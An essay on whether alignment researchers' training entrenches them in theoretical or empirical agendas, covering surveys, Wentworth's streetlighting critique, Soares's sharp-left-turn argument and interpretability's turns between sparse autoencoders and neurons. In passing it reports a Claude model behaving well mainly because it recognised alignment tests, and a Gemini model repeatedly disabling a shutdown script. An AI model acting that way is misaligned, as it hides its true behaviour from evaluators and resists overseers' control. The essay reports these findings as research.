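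One commenter abandoned the survey because it was too long, and suspected that most people who finished it were junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

In the same discussion, Ryan Kidd of MATS came closest to linking agendas with training. Among 719 MATS applicants, interest in reverse-engineering networks skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance most towards women. Kidd suggested this might be because physics and software engineering are about 80% male, while the humanities are about 60% female. This is only a guess, because Kidd used the gender balance of whole fields rather than the applicants' own degrees.

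### An attempt to predict who would be interested

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for traits that predict which machine-learning researchers will take an interest in alignment. Gates had interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in early 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asked the researchers what they thought.

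Researchers' sympathy for the arguments seemed to vary by subfield. It was higher in reinforcement learning than in computer vision, for example, but Gates called the subfield results "chaotic" and warned readers not to trust them.

Part of the difficulty was deciding how to classify people. When the analysts went by how people described their work in the interview, 44% of the theorists never accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems would dangerously fail to do what their designers intended. The figure was 56% when the analysts used websites and Google Scholar profiles instead. Each group contained only 16 people. Anyone who sorts alignment researchers by training will face the same difficulty, since many have studied more than one subject.

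Gates asked researchers what would lead them to work on alignment, and they wanted to hear about projects close to their existing interests and skills. This preference could be an early sign of entrenchment, but comparative advantage explains it at least as well.

Gates also wrote to participants five or six months later, and 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. None of those 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment, but Gates asked only about half of the participants that question, so some of the 12 may not have been asked. Even so, asking researchers whether they would switch agendas seems a poor substitute for recording whether they do. Gates found no good way to predict from people's background who would change their mind.

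### One table with two possible histories

Suppose that someone did survey both training and agenda. In this invented example, the survey covers 100 alignment researchers.

| Training | Theoretical agenda | Empirical agenda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Machine learning | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Three quarters of the mathematicians work on theory, compared with a tenth of the people from machine learning. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, but either selection or entrenchment could produce it.

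In the first history, all 100 people still work on the kind of agenda they started with. Theory mentors wanted people who could write proofs and empirical mentors wanted engineers, so 30 mathematicians and six machine-learning researchers began in theory and the other 64 people began in experiments. Neither kind of work has since become a worse choice, and all 100 would switch if theirs did, so nobody is entrenched.

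In the second history, all 100 researchers began in theory because the models of the time were too weak to be worth experimenting on. Then models improved, and experiments became the better option for 90% of each group, which is 36 mathematicians and 54 machine-learning researchers. All 54 machine-learning researchers moved to experiments, but only ten of the 36 mathematicians did. The other 26 stayed because their training kept them from giving experiments a fair trial. This leaves 30 mathematicians and six machine-learning researchers in theory, the same numbers as in the first history, but 26 of the mathematicians are now entrenched.

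Surveying 10,000 people would not help, because both histories would still produce the same percentages. Finding no correlation wouldn't rule out entrenchment either. Suppose that in the second history the machine-learning researchers had been as reluctant to move as the mathematicians, so that 75% of each group stayed in theory. The correlation would vanish, but the number of entrenched people would rise from 26 to 65.

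### Following the same people over time

Telling these histories apart requires records of the same researchers over several years. In the invented example, knowing each researcher's agenda at entry would be enough, since 30 mathematicians began in theory in the first history and all 40 did in the second. Real careers will be a mixture of the two, so the records also need to show what researchers do after evidence emerges against their agenda. If the mathematicians and the machine-learning researchers in theory then leave it at the same rate, selection at entry is probably the main reason for the correlation. If the mathematicians mostly stay, selection at entry can't fully explain the correlation unless they were more committed to theory from the start.

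Researchers who are slow to switch agendas may be retraining rather than reluctant. A mathematician might decide to switch within a month and then need a year to learn the engineering. The records should include the dates when each person learned of the evidence, began retraining and started a first project on the new agenda, and when any grant for the old work ended. They should also cover people who left the field, and list those who haven't switched by the end of the study as "not yet" rather than "never".

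Analysts need to decide what counts as evidence against an agenda before looking at which researchers changed agendas. Otherwise, an analyst who dislikes theory could treat every disappointing theorem as a reason for theorists to switch. The discovery that models can recognise tests would be a fairly good choice. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes polls that include a question about the value of benchmarks as models get better at noticing tests. Asking the same people that question every year, and recording their training and current work, would show whether their opinions change and whether their research changes accordingly. The group would have to be large, because a panel of 15 researchers, like the one in CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, is too small to divide by training.

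MATS may be best placed to collect such records, because it has applications from five cohorts and already surveys its alumni. In 2025, it asked them about their employers, funding and publications, and 123 responded. It could also ask about their degree subject, their first agenda and their current one. But participation is voluntary, and people who have left alignment are probably the least likely to reply.

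Arb Research's annual reviews could show who published on what over time. But according to *Methodology*, the 2025 review replaced a division between control and understanding with one between black-box and white-box methods, so some researchers might appear to have changed approaches when only the review's categories changed.

Even with complete records of this kind, it would be hard to tell entrenchment from comparative advantage. A mathematician who stays in theory because she would make a mediocre engineer has the same dates in her record as one who never gave experiments a fair trial, so tests like those suggested for Mira would still be necessary.

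There are no published figures on how many alignment researchers have changed agendas after contrary evidence, how long they took, or whether either depends on what they trained in.

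## What alignment researchers say about each other's training

Without such figures, alignment researchers have had to judge each other from experience, sometimes scathingly. A few prominent theorists think most experimenters choose problems for being easy. Critics of theory think its supporters keep proving things about imaginary systems when they could be experimenting on real ones. Most of the arguments behind these complaints are not about entrenchment, although the complaints themselves sound as if they are.

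### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers choose problems on which progress is easy over those that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is".

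In the post, Wentworth takes this as given, refers doubters to other posts, and tries to explain how it came about. His main explanation is a story about two invented computer science graduates who join a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He carries on and funders keep paying him because he has some small but tangible results, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

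The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough results to keep their funding. After two years, two people remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems, although nobody's thinking has become rigid.

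This is selection rather than entrenchment. Alice is unusually flexible, since she drops her problem within months of seeing that she can't solve it. Bob is harder to classify. His early results may have fixed him on debate, much as five practice problems fixed many of Luchins's participants on one rule. But Wentworth thinks that people with Bob's background lack the skill to make progress on the hard problems. If he is right, Bob couldn't make progress on them, so avoiding them doesn't make him entrenched.

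Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, and that his model would produce the same field whether or not they are. So the model can't support the claim it is meant to explain. The example also assumes a good deal about ELK and debate. A few months without progress is weak evidence that someone can't solve a problem, and the theoretical objections to debate show only that it might fail in the worst case, not that it will fail in practice.

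Wentworth adds a second kind of selection, in which companies choose between ideas. A hypothetical chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build advanced AI but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two thinkers. Eliezer's view implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while Paul's view, interpreted loosely, allows it. Sam adopts Paul's view, and a version even friendlier to racing spreads through the company. Employees who learn alignment there could share an assumption that none of them chose. That could narrow their thinking later, but Sam's choice comes from his incentives, not his training.

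### When the easy problem is the right one

About a year after the post appeared, members of LessWrong, the web forum that hosts it, reviewed and voted on posts from 2024. In a review, Thomas Kwa gave Wentworth's post −4 points. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists Kwa's review among the more interesting ones, but notes that these were not generally the reviews its author most agreed with.

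Kwa argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. A sensible researcher considers how much an extra year of work would raise the chance of success, as well as how much success would matter. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100 points, and a year of one person's work raises the chance of solving it by 0.1 percentage points. That year is worth 0.1 points on average. If an easier problem is worth only 5 points, but a year's work raises the chance of solving it by 10 percentage points, that year is worth 0.5 points on average, five times as much.

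The answer depends on valuing a solution to the easier problem at 5 points. If it were worth 0.2 points, a year spent on it would yield 0.02, and the hard problem would be five times as good. Wentworth believes that most current work resembles this second case, while Kwa thinks much of it resembles the first. The joke leaves out this disagreement because the drunk knows he lost his keys in the park. Alignment researchers don't know which problems are worth solving, and some think the easier ones may well be.

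Kwa also cites Leo Gao's observation that in many fields most work is bad, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Expecting alignment to be different sets a very high standard. But Wentworth is more concerned with which ideas spread than with how much work is poor. If funders and newcomers mainly copy work on easy problems, the few people doing something better will find it harder to recruit successors.

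Popularity was a poor guide to what would matter in mainstream AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and few people noticed the first major paper on how models improve with scale, but both turned out to be very important. A field can reward the wrong papers for years and still make progress, as long as someone keeps funding unpopular work.

### Flinching from a hard problem

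Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he also sees individual newcomers drifting towards easy problems. His example is Carol, who is starting to understand ELK. She realises that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide some problems completely and spoil the signals used for training. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, but she sees no way to begin and within seconds turns back to something easier.

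In Wentworth's account, Carol flinches from the harder problems first and finds reasons afterward. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say that partial progress is still useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems for us. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

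Carol's case is closer to the experiments on experts, since it concerns an individual who turns away from an option, but the mechanism is different. The chess players missed the shorter mate because a familiar pattern kept drawing their eyes to the wrong squares. Carol sees the hard problem clearly for a few seconds, then leaves it because she has nothing to try. She is a newcomer with little training to hold her back, and Wentworth thinks she needs more training.

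His evidence for flinching comes mainly from conversations. He also mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* at the first attempt. They reportedly often made an assumption and then insisted that the level was impossible without it. That is a recognisable mistake in a puzzle game, where every level has a solution. But Carol may be right when she says that a research problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption.

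Wentworth's version of the flinching model is also hard to test. He thinks a person who is flinching will always find another rationalisation, so if Carol answers one objection after another, her answers can count as further evidence that she is flinching. But someone with good reasons for her choice would also keep answering objections. A more informative test would be to give Carol a promising first step on the hard problem and see whether she takes it. If she does, she was stuck, but if she still prefers her old work, she may be flinching or may have judged that the step leads nowhere.

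### Would physicists do better?

Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can make progress on the hard problems. He thinks they need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate. He doesn't require a doctorate, and has only an undergraduate degree himself, but he thinks doctorates in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, give people less general technical skill than one in physics. He says that when physicists understand the hard parts of alignment, they tend to see ways to start on them immediately. He later explained that this is mainly because physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can notice when a new problem resembles a familiar one and use the same tools.

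He blames the shortage of such people mostly on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He believes its student clubs have been the main route into alignment and attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He has tried training people instead and found no substitute for years of technical study.

Wentworth, who makes the best-known complaint about the experimental mainstream, blames too little training rather than too much. If he is right, people become more willing to take on unfamiliar problems as they learn more, and six years of studying physics would make Bob more flexible. That prediction agrees with the chess experiments and contradicts the idea that expertise makes researchers rigid.

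Kwa objects that Wentworth gets several checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS fellows. Undergraduates made up only about a fifth of the fellows in roughly the four cohorts before the post, and student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations and posts on X, among others. These figures weaken Wentworth's account of how people entered the field more than his claim about skill, because a working software engineer may know no more applied mathematics than an undergraduate.

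The evidence that physicists do better is thin. Wentworth's main example is the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, most of whom saw ways to attack the hard problems. But people who see no way to do so have little reason to attend. Nobody appears to have compared how physicists and machine-learning engineers work on the same unfamiliar problem.

Seeing a foothold immediately is also ambiguous. Strong chess players saw smothered mate at once, and it was a real solution too. A physicist who immediately compares a neural network to a gas with billions of particles may have found the right tool or may only be recognising something familiar, and would feel equally confident either way. The pivot penalty is another reason for caution, because physicists have further to move than machine-learning researchers do.

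Wentworth wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues reward progress on the hard problems. This would protect them from the incentives that keep Bob on debate. But it would also surround them with people who learned the same methods and are less likely to suggest others.

Kwa suspects that about 80% of Wentworth's post is a person who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average alignment researcher doesn't. If so, Wentworth's accusation would also apply to him, because his own training would be shaping what he counts as a hard problem and a promising start. This is plausible, but Kwa has no better evidence about how Wentworth thinks than Wentworth has about how Carol thinks. Wentworth's preference may also have come before his training, since people often study physics because they already like that way of thinking.

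People with tastes similar to Wentworth's don't all agree with him, either. Kwa reports that, among ILIAD's participants, Vanessa Kosoy liked the post, while Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel complained that Wentworth makes little effort to understand the work he criticises. Someone can think that too few people work on theory without thinking that the experimenters are wasting their time.

### Plans that miss the hard part

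Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early theoretical work on alignment, made a related complaint two years earlier in *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge* (2022), though it was more about the content of people's plans than their psychology. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new domains, and that whatever kept the system aligned until then will not extend with them. He calls this the sharp left turn. He usually compares it to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but also made them clever enough to invent birth control.

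Soares considers whether the plans of about a dozen researchers would help with this problem. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is a harder target, because an honest answer depends on what the listener will understand by it. The plan would work if we could keep such a system aimed at a goal we chose, but that is the problem it was meant to solve.

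Another plan, based on ELK, is to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compares this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists decode vision quite well and follow the animals' progress up to primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that worked on vision can't interpret its thoughts about topology.

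He is less critical of interpretability and thinks it deserves more effort. But to solve the hard problem, its tools would have to keep working after the sharp left turn and help people understand the system well enough to redirect it. In 2022 he thought most interpretability researchers were aiming at much easier targets. He considers Wentworth's own agenda, which looks for concepts that any capable mind would share, one of the few that address the hard problem directly, though he doesn't expect it to succeed.

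Soares's overall impression is that most newcomers choose research that has little to do with the difficult part of the problem. In his words, the danger is less "death by problem too hard" than "death by problem not assailed". He says that the people he criticises are commendable. Most of the conversations in his post are imaginary, and he warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans.

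Training plays almost no part in this argument. Whether the researchers are passing over a better option depends on whether the sharp left turn will happen, and many of them don't expect it. An engineer who thinks that abilities and alignment will improve together has no reason to demand a plan that works even if they don't. She and Soares disagree about the problem, and might still disagree if they had attended the same university.

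Experiments on current models can't easily settle the disagreement, because Soares's view predicts little additional evidence before the dangerous moment. When critics say they will update if language models turn out to be strangely bad at ethical questions, he answers that he never expected them to be. His view could still be true, but a theory that predicts so little early evidence gives its supporters few occasions to change their minds. Colleagues can therefore learn very little about Soares's flexibility from the fact that he still believes it.

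His strongest argument is for spreading the field's effort across more agendas, and people can accept it without accepting his forecast. He would feel much better about a field in which two hundred people pursued a hundred largely unrelated agendas, each of which would solve a large part of the problem if it worked, even if he doubted every one of them. This argument holds whether the present concentration comes from entrenchment, funding or honest agreement.

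A more favourable reviewer of Wentworth's post, who gave it +4, questions an assumption that Wentworth and Soares share. Both work backwards from the goal and judge research by whether it confronts the central problem. The reviewer thinks people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if these are well developed enough, and would rather the field aimed at deep scientific understanding than at solving one big problem.

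The condition about well-developed taste is important because taste comes largely from training. Alignment researchers don't get clear results as regularly as chess players do, so their taste may come mainly from what their supervisors and reviewers liked. A machine-learning researcher who followed their curiosity would then keep returning to familiar questions while feeling that they were choosing freely.

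### Proofs about the wrong systems

Critics of theory point out that deep learning has advanced mainly through experiments, intuition and tricks that worked before anyone could explain them. They argue that people will probably have to align these systems by trial and error too, and that researchers who rely on proofs have chosen a method with a poor record on this kind of problem. Some of these critics also fault experimenters, because they think most current experiments test techniques that will fail once models become too capable for people to supervise.

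A more specific criticism is that early alignment theorists had in mind systems unlike the ones developers later built. Some work in agent foundations assumed an agent with unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between the agent's reasoning and the world outside it. Early arguments about the danger of AI also relied heavily on the comparison with evolution. In the mid-2010s, neural networks began to succeed at one task after another. Developers don't write a goal into such a network, as they might for an idealised agent, and training one differs in many ways from natural selection. The harshest critics say that alignment had no firm contact with reality until researchers began experimenting on trained models, and that waiting so long was the field's worst mistake.

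Stuart Armstrong came to a milder form of this view after many years of theoretical work on how an AI system should extend a learned goal to situations its training didn't cover. In correspondence that Soares published, Armstrong says that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful but had "(temporarily?) run their course", and that practical experiments were now necessary and would eventually lead to new theory.

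Armstrong's team began with image classifiers. In the labelled training pictures, a person's expression always matched a word written on the image, so a classifier could learn to rely on either the face or the word. The team then added unlabelled pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. A good system should detect that its labels fit two different rules and prompt a person to specify which one was intended. Armstrong hoped to extend the method to language models and other systems.

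Soares thought this was worth doing but shallow, because asking about unclear cases helps only if the system is already trying to do what people want. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Armstrong's collaborator Rebecca Gorman agreed that aligning advanced AI isn't just a larger version of making a classifier robust, but argued that researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study today.

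Armstrong spent years on one approach, decided that it had stopped producing insights, and took up another. His decision shows that long experience of theory doesn't always prevent a researcher from leaving it. But he is only one person, and theorists who stayed with theory may have had equally good reasons.

### The theorists' answer

Theorists reply that unrealistic assumptions are a normal scientific tool. Machine-learning researchers, for example, find it useful to know that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any continuous function, a well-known theorem, although nobody can build a network of unlimited size. Assuming unlimited computing power can similarly help separate problems that more computing would solve from those that would remain. Theorists were also among the first to worry about the boundary between an agent and the world. Embedded agency, one of the main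 topics in agent foundations, is the study of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it.

This is a good defence of idealisation in general, but it doesn't show that any particular idealisation was useful. For that, a theorist would have to show that a result still holds, at least roughly, when computing power is limited or the boundary is blurred. Only some theorems will pass this test, so the age of the theory matters less than critics suggest.

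Theorists also question whether today's models are the right systems for an approach to fit. They care most about systems far more capable than people, which don't exist yet. An experimenter who measures a current model's honesty has to assume that the result will carry over to those systems, which is as untested as the theorist's own assumption. The finding that models often recognise tests supports the theorists' reply, but it came from experiments.

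The critics' best remaining argument is that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning when they get no feedback on their mistakes. A proof can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is about anything that matters. Engineers have often done well with little theory, as when lens makers built telescopes before scientists had a good account of optics. Theorists answer that a bad telescope shows a blurred image and harms nobody, whereas an AI system might look fine until it is too powerful to correct.

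Theorists themselves acknowledge that progress is slow. Soares wrote in 2022 that, at the previous decade's pace, research like that of some MIRI-supported theorists would take about a century to reach the understanding needed to align a mind. He hoped that early breakthroughs might speed up the work, or that fifty people would find something that three to six had missed. If advanced AI is only a few years away, a theorist needs a good reason to think that either will happen in time.

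### Did the theorists wait too long?

The accusation that theorists were slow to take up experiments is closer to a charge of entrenchment than anything Wentworth says about Bob or Carol, because it describes trained people who kept their methods after the systems had changed. Each part of the test for entrenchment still needs evidence.

Criticism of theorists for not running experiments holds only if experiments were the better option at the time. By the mid-2010s neural networks could classify images and play games, but they couldn't hold a conversation or carry out a plan, so a theorist interested in deception might have learned little from them. The case for experiments became much stronger as language models improved. Critics therefore have a better argument if they date the mistake to 2022 rather than 2015, because the earlier date relies on knowledge that nobody had then.

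The theorists also count as entrenched only if they could have switched to experimental work. Some of them could program well, but others would have needed years to become useful engineers. Theory may have been the second group's comparative advantage, particularly since thousands of machine-learning researchers could run experiments and very few people could do the theorists' work.

Finally, for the critics to be right, the researchers' training must be what stopped them. The critics offer no direct evidence of this, and there are other possible explanations. MIRI's researchers expected theory to be necessary because of what they believed about future systems. Funders and colleagues who shared that belief supported them, and people who lost interest in theory could leave. To show that mathematical habits made the difference, a critic could compare theorists trained in mathematics with people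 who had the same beliefs and funding but trained as engineers.

Theorists also risk spending years on a problem that is irrelevant or has no solution, which is closer to entrenchment than streetlighting is. They disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and at most one of two incompatible lists of the central problems can be right, so some of them are probably working on such a problem. Persisting for years without results looks admirable if the problem turns out to matter, but there may be no way to tell until much later whether it does. Alice, who left after a few months, risked giving up too early on a problem that matters.

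### Motives and merits

Selection and flinching can affect any group, including the critics' own. A theory programme that tolerates years without results will tend to keep the people most confident in theory and lose the doubters. A mathematician can also flinch from a messy experiment that might show an elegant model doesn't apply, and then justify this by saying that current systems are too primitive to be informative. Wentworth's models would describe this mathematician about as well as they describe Bob and Carol.

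A third reviewer dismissed Wentworth's post as armchair psychologising about the "cognitive deficits" of people who disagree with him. Wentworth had apologised for this in advance, admitting that he was speculating about the ways many researchers are being stupid and that they would consider it unfair. But he thought that the post was important enough to write anyway, and that arguing against each researcher's reasons first would have taken hundreds of pages.

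The most important question is whether an approach works, and a researcher's reasons for choosing it don't answer that. Even if Bob chose debate because it was easy, stayed because of a grant and never seriously considered the alternatives, debate might still be the best way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. To find out, researchers would have to study debate itself, for instance by testing whether judges reach the right answer when one side is lying. Likewise, Wentworth's criticism of the field could be correct even if he made it only because he likes physics.

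Motives and training do matter to people who can't assess the research themselves. A funder with no technical background has to rely on advisers, and should want to know whether they all learned the same methods from the same few groups. If they did, forty favourable opinions may be little better evidence than one or two. That would be a reason to consult someone with different training, but not yet to reject the proposal.

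## Research programmes that changed course

Some research groups have changed their approach and published their reasons. Their documents show roughly when the contrary evidence appeared and how long the old work continued afterwards. These records are useful because nobody can check what a researcher was thinking when they chose a problem. In two unusually well-documented cases, interpretability researchers have changed their minds twice in a few years about how to break a neural network into parts, and MIRI moved from proving theorems about AI to warning the public about it.

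### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each output a number. Early interpretability researchers tried to understand image models in the obvious way, by looking at what made each neuron respond. They found that some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in a model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

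The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons. For example, two neurons might have the values (1, 1) for a car, (1, −1) for a cat and (−1, 0) for a dog. The first neuron responds to both cars and cats, so it is hard to interpret on its own, but cars and cats can still be told apart by the two values together. This works only while few concepts are active at once. A car, a cat and two dogs would add up to (0, 0), the same as an empty picture.

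A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for the sparse coding that Mira does, is an additional network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns a list x of the original network's internal activity into a much longer list of features, then uses the features to rebuild x. Developers train it to keep this quantity low:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, and λ sets the size of the penalty for each extra feature. The first term pushes the autoencoder to preserve information, and the second pushes it to leave most features at zero for each input. In the example, a good autoencoder would describe (3, −3) as "cat, strength 3". Researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

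*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata recalls the numbers behind this claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). A rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. An OpenAI project in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2024 Anthropic scaled sparse autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and by then much of the field was working on the method.

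### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's internal activations using a given number of features. Nanda, who leads the team, later admitted that he had learned little in the first half of that year because nobody knew how much a better score mattered.

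Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the method was useful for a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

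One classifier was a linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. The others could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the sparse autoencoder classifiers to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because their few, meaningful features should make them less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The probe scored 0.999, which means it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. Classifiers with a single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. Those with about 20 features could, but they still fell short of the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also lost some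 of the necessary information, since a linear probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its training data. A feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well turned out to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only its harmless training prompts contained questions. Correcting this probably improved the linear probe too.

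Smith and colleagues cut back their work on sparse autoencoders, but they said this experiment alone would not have led them to do so. Other teams had tried the method on other tasks with similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, for example, reports that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under difficult conditions. The same researchers had reached a less negative conclusion a few months earlier.

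Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test what it seemed to, because even an autoencoder that captured every concept perfectly might not beat an ordinary probe, which learns directly from labelled examples of what it has to detect. He thought some of the evidence should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded his objection by writing that they were no longer sure even an ideal autoencoder should win. They cut back their autoencoder work anyway, which makes it less likely that they were looking for an excuse to continue it.

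### From complete explanations to useful ones

In December 2025 the team announced a larger change. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead start from safety problems and use the simplest method that worked.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but mostly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from its activity while it was running, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of work, did no better.

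About 17 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the negative results, and another nine passed before the team announced its new goals. At least one person, Tan (2024), explained a similar change of direction in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, three months before the negative results came out.

The Google DeepMind researchers changed direction together and did not have to retrain in a new field, because most of their skills still applied. They still manipulate models' internal activity and are still good at working out which of several explanations for a strange behaviour is right. For instance, when a Gemini model kept disabling a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They made the prompt clearer and the behaviour stopped.

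Anthropic's interpretability team later made a similar move, for partly different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned from fully decomposing models towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to new needs. For example, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers increasingly have to look inside them. The team still works on its old tool, the sparse autoencoder, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* from June 2026 includes work on a new kind.

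### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, other researchers had gone back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that tracing how a language model produces an answer takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of a whole layer of neurons rather than the activations of individual neurons, which may be why neurons had looked so much worse.

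In October, Cammarata challenged the original evidence for superposition, some of which was Cammarata's own. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons and that later neurons would read it out. This became the standard example of superposition. When Cammarata re-examined it, however, no later neuron turned out to read the car feature out. Cammarata knows of no second published example.

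InceptionV1 itself also turned out to be a poor guide to similar models. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but when Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata divides each neuron into two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this account, many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one job that then expanded. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

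The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and scoring methods, so they don't show a rise. Cammarata counts a pole as having one main job even if it also has smaller, related ones, and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation to consider.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for a different model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a given neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

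The share of neurons that matter seems to vary a lot between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a little-read forum post, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons at each step and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many. Even if each neuron were perfectly clear, a large model might still be too big to follow.

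*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, answered three common objections to using neurons to interpret models. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

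In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, contrary to the earlier objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts. This is compatible with the old observation that a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds the word "John".

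Another objection was that concepts change form from one layer to the next, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers. Models do spread facts over many neurons, which was the last objection, but most of those neurons turned out to represent something related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them.

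In a second part on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the linear probe Mira's colleague uses would still be the better lie detector. Neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

### Entrenchment or a reasonable wait?

The case that expertise entrenched researchers in sparse autoencoders is weak. Linear probes were old, needed little compute and were familiar to everyone in the field, so Google DeepMind's team had a better option for detection available. A commenter in the discussion with Marks adds that a MATS project found in 2023 that simple methods worked very well, but published the results only as one figure in a larger paper. Google DeepMind could probably have run its own comparison a year earlier.

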